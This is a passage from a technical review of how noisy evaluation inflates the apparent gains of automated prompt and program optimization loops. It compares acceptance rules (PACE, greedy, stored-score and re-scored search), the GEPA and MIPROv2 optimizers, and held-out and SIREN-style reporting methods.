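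In one experiment, Shawn gave Qwen2.5 models an instruction containing a harmful sentence that a rewrite could remove. Greedy loops accepted about three rewrites per run, of which 30% to 42% did not help, while loops with PACE accepted only the one real improvement. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the true gain was 57 points under both rules. For the 3-billion model, it was 74 points with PACE and 54 with greedy acceptance, a difference that Shawn considers within the noise of five runs. In a second experiment, which had no large improvement to find, PACE accepted almost no rewrites, while greedy loops accepted 13 to 21 per run. At least 72% of those were useless, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points with greedy acceptance.

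The size of the available gains probably explains much of the disagreement with Hu and Tang. PACE needs at least eight more wins than losses to reach a wealth of 20, or a 20-point lead on 40 items. A rewrite that gains 57 points easily exceeds that. In Hu and Tang's Qwen2.5 runs, the first rewrites on TREC gained only about 5 to 7 points on average, and a test this strict rejects nearly all gains of that size. With 16 items, PACE improved isolated decisions by only 0.02 points over doing nothing. When Shawn weakened the harmful sentence so that removing it gained about 18 points, greedy loops gained slightly more than loops with PACE, 18 points against 14.

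### Two prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang then tested two published tools that improve instructions automatically. GEPA uses a model's failures to write new instructions, then returns the version that scores best on a validation set it reuses throughout. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of instructions and searches among them. A 4-billion-parameter model did the tasks, and a 27-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions. The table gives average gains, in points, across five runs, with GEPA stopped after 2,250 evaluations.

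| Tool and task | Validation items | Gain on validation items | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 validation items, GEPA's validation scores overstated the gain on TREC by 26.5 points, but the instructions it found were about as good as those it found with 256. Each instruction takes less evaluation with the smaller set, so GEPA kept 91 instructions in its pool instead of 9, and the wider search apparently made up for the noisier scores. MIPROv2 tries about the same instructions with either set, so using 256 items took 16 times as much evaluation but measured them more accurately, and its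 true gain on TREC doubled.

The one-round formula, with N set to the size of the pool, tracks how the overstatement changes with the number of items and the width of the search. But where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted value. GEPA admits instructions to its pool partly because of their validation scores, so the pool is already a selected group.

### Storing scores or measuring them again

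Lock-in requires the search to keep the incumbent's old score. Li compares this stored-score search with re-scored search, which measures both the incumbent and the new candidate again at every comparison. Re-scoring removes the luck in the incumbent's old score, but it also lets a worse candidate replace a better one whenever the new errors make it score higher.

Li's theory predicts where the gains and losses in re-scored search balance. Proposals are reversible if, without selection, the search would move from A to B as often as from B to A. If the proposals are reversible and the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution, the long-run chance of finding the search at a candidate with true value v is proportional to exp(βv) times the chance without selection. Best-of-N performs the same reweighting under Gumbel errors, but on a different starting distribution. When each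 comparison uses a fresh batch of test items, β is approximately 1.6 times the square root of the batch size, divided by the standard deviation of the score difference on one item. Quadrupling the batch size therefore doubles β.

Stored-score search did much better in Li's simulation, where the errors were as large as the real differences in quality. After 8,192 evaluations it had reached a true value of 3.52, compared with 2.69 for best-of-N and 1.14 for re-scored search. However, its stored score was 3.62 too high, the least accurate forecast of the three.

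Stored-score search lost its advantage over re-scored search, given the same number of evaluations, when Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote programs for bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible. With one test instance per comparison, the stored score overstated true quality by about three times the improvement that 64 instances would have brought. In the second half of the runs, stored-score search accepted at most 1.5 new programs per run on average, while re-scored search accepted 5.5 to 13. Li suggests that re-scored search benefits from testing both programs on the same instances, which cancels differences in difficulty. These results come from a single exploratory setting with six runs per condition.

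Li also tested whether the theory predicts the level that re-scored search reaches, recording each prediction before the search began. The only prediction that held up well was the weakest, that larger batches lead to better programs, which any account of noisy selection implies. On bin packing, searches that edited the current program achieved 62% to 88% of the predicted gain after 150 steps, while searches that wrote new programs achieved 109% to 119%.

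When searches using small edits started from a program above the predicted level, they fell below that level and were still below it after 300 steps. Li then compared twelve starting programs of nearly equal true quality. Programs selected by an earlier search lost more quality than programs reached by wandering without selection, but the difference was unclear over the first 50 steps and only narrowly passed Li's test after 300.

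On bin packing, the shortfall was larger when new programs resembled their predecessors more closely. Li registered a test of this pattern on prompt optimization, and the pattern reversed. With small edits, the search reached 76% accuracy, while the theory predicted 47%. The calibration runs were still getting worse when Li used them to make the prediction, which may explain the error. An analyst therefore can't yet use a short calibration run to forecast what a long search will find.

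### Reporting the result

A small set of held-out items improves the forecast of a loop's final gain, whatever rule the loop uses. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the incumbent after 19 rounds on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 items uses to score rewrites. The loop's own forecast was too high by 10.8 points on average, with a root-mean-square error of 15.5 points. Using the 64 items removed the bias and cut the error to 5.7 points.

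That error is nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points, so detecting a gain of a few points takes several hundred items. A loop that already selects on 256 items doesn't need the 64-item check, because its own estimate has an error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the check.

Shrinking each accepted gain using only the loop's own scores also removed most of the average bias at 16 items. But it left errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points in individual settings, because it can't correct an error that all the rewrites in a round share.

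*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate protocol called SIREN, which controls the accuracy of the final report but doesn't affect which changes a loop accepts. After the search ends, the analyst freezes a shortlist and takes a separate pool of items. SIREN splits the pool many times, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to measure them, and averages the results. Its confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both the weights and the measurements. In tests with eleven models on a set of exam questions, reporting the winner's own score sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default.

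SIREN's guarantee applies to a given shortlist and requires weights that change smoothly with the scores, so it doesn't directly cover picking the top candidate. In the main experiments, a candidate's weight is proportional to exp(score), with scores between 0 and 1. A candidate that scores 60% therefore gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 50%, and the reported number is close to the average of the shortlist. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this number may differ from the value of the candidate the search returns.

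Fresh measurements also have to come from the system that will use the result. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) chose corrections for a 7-billion-parameter agent's failed attempts by having a model try each correction several times. Twenty trials with a 14-billion-parameter model were no more useful for choosing corrections than two trials with the agent itself.

### Support for the five views

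These experiments support measuring the winner again when the goal is to forecast its value. Remeasuring it on items the search had not used corrected the forecast in every setting, without a model of the errors. But select-then-confirm, which applies a similar idea to every decision, lost slightly more than it gained.

The evidence supports shrinkage and effective competition for a single round. The model that predicted the first-round overstatement combines them by removing the error that rewrites share and then shrinking what remains. However, it does not reliably handle an incumbent that won on the same evaluation items.

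None of the rules deducted an amount based on the number of rewrites, but the results are discouraging for that approach. A greedy run considers about 80 rewrites, for which the union-bound penalty at delta = 0.05 is 3.84 standard errors. With 16 items and a standard error of 7.9 points, a rewrite would have to gain about 30 points, more than most runs gained in total. With 256 items, the required gain falls to about 7.6 points. The penalty also lacks a guarantee, because each rewrite depends on earlier results.

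GEPA searched about ten times as widely with 16 items as with 256, and the instructions it found were no worse. But the tasks had known right answers, so the scores contained few systematic flaws for a wider search to exploit, and there was little reason to limit selection.

Hu and Tang's loops changed only written instructions and used models with at most 27 billion parameters. Li's programs came from stronger models, but that work tested a theory of re-scored search and did not compare acceptance rules. A system that mostly proposes real improvements would have a positive m, which would put the Bayesian threshold below zero and make even greedy acceptance too strict. Tasks in which an agent acts over many steps could instead need a stricter threshold. Their outcomes vary between attempts, and if that variation differs between candidates, the model predicts a larger overstatement for the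 same spread of true gains.
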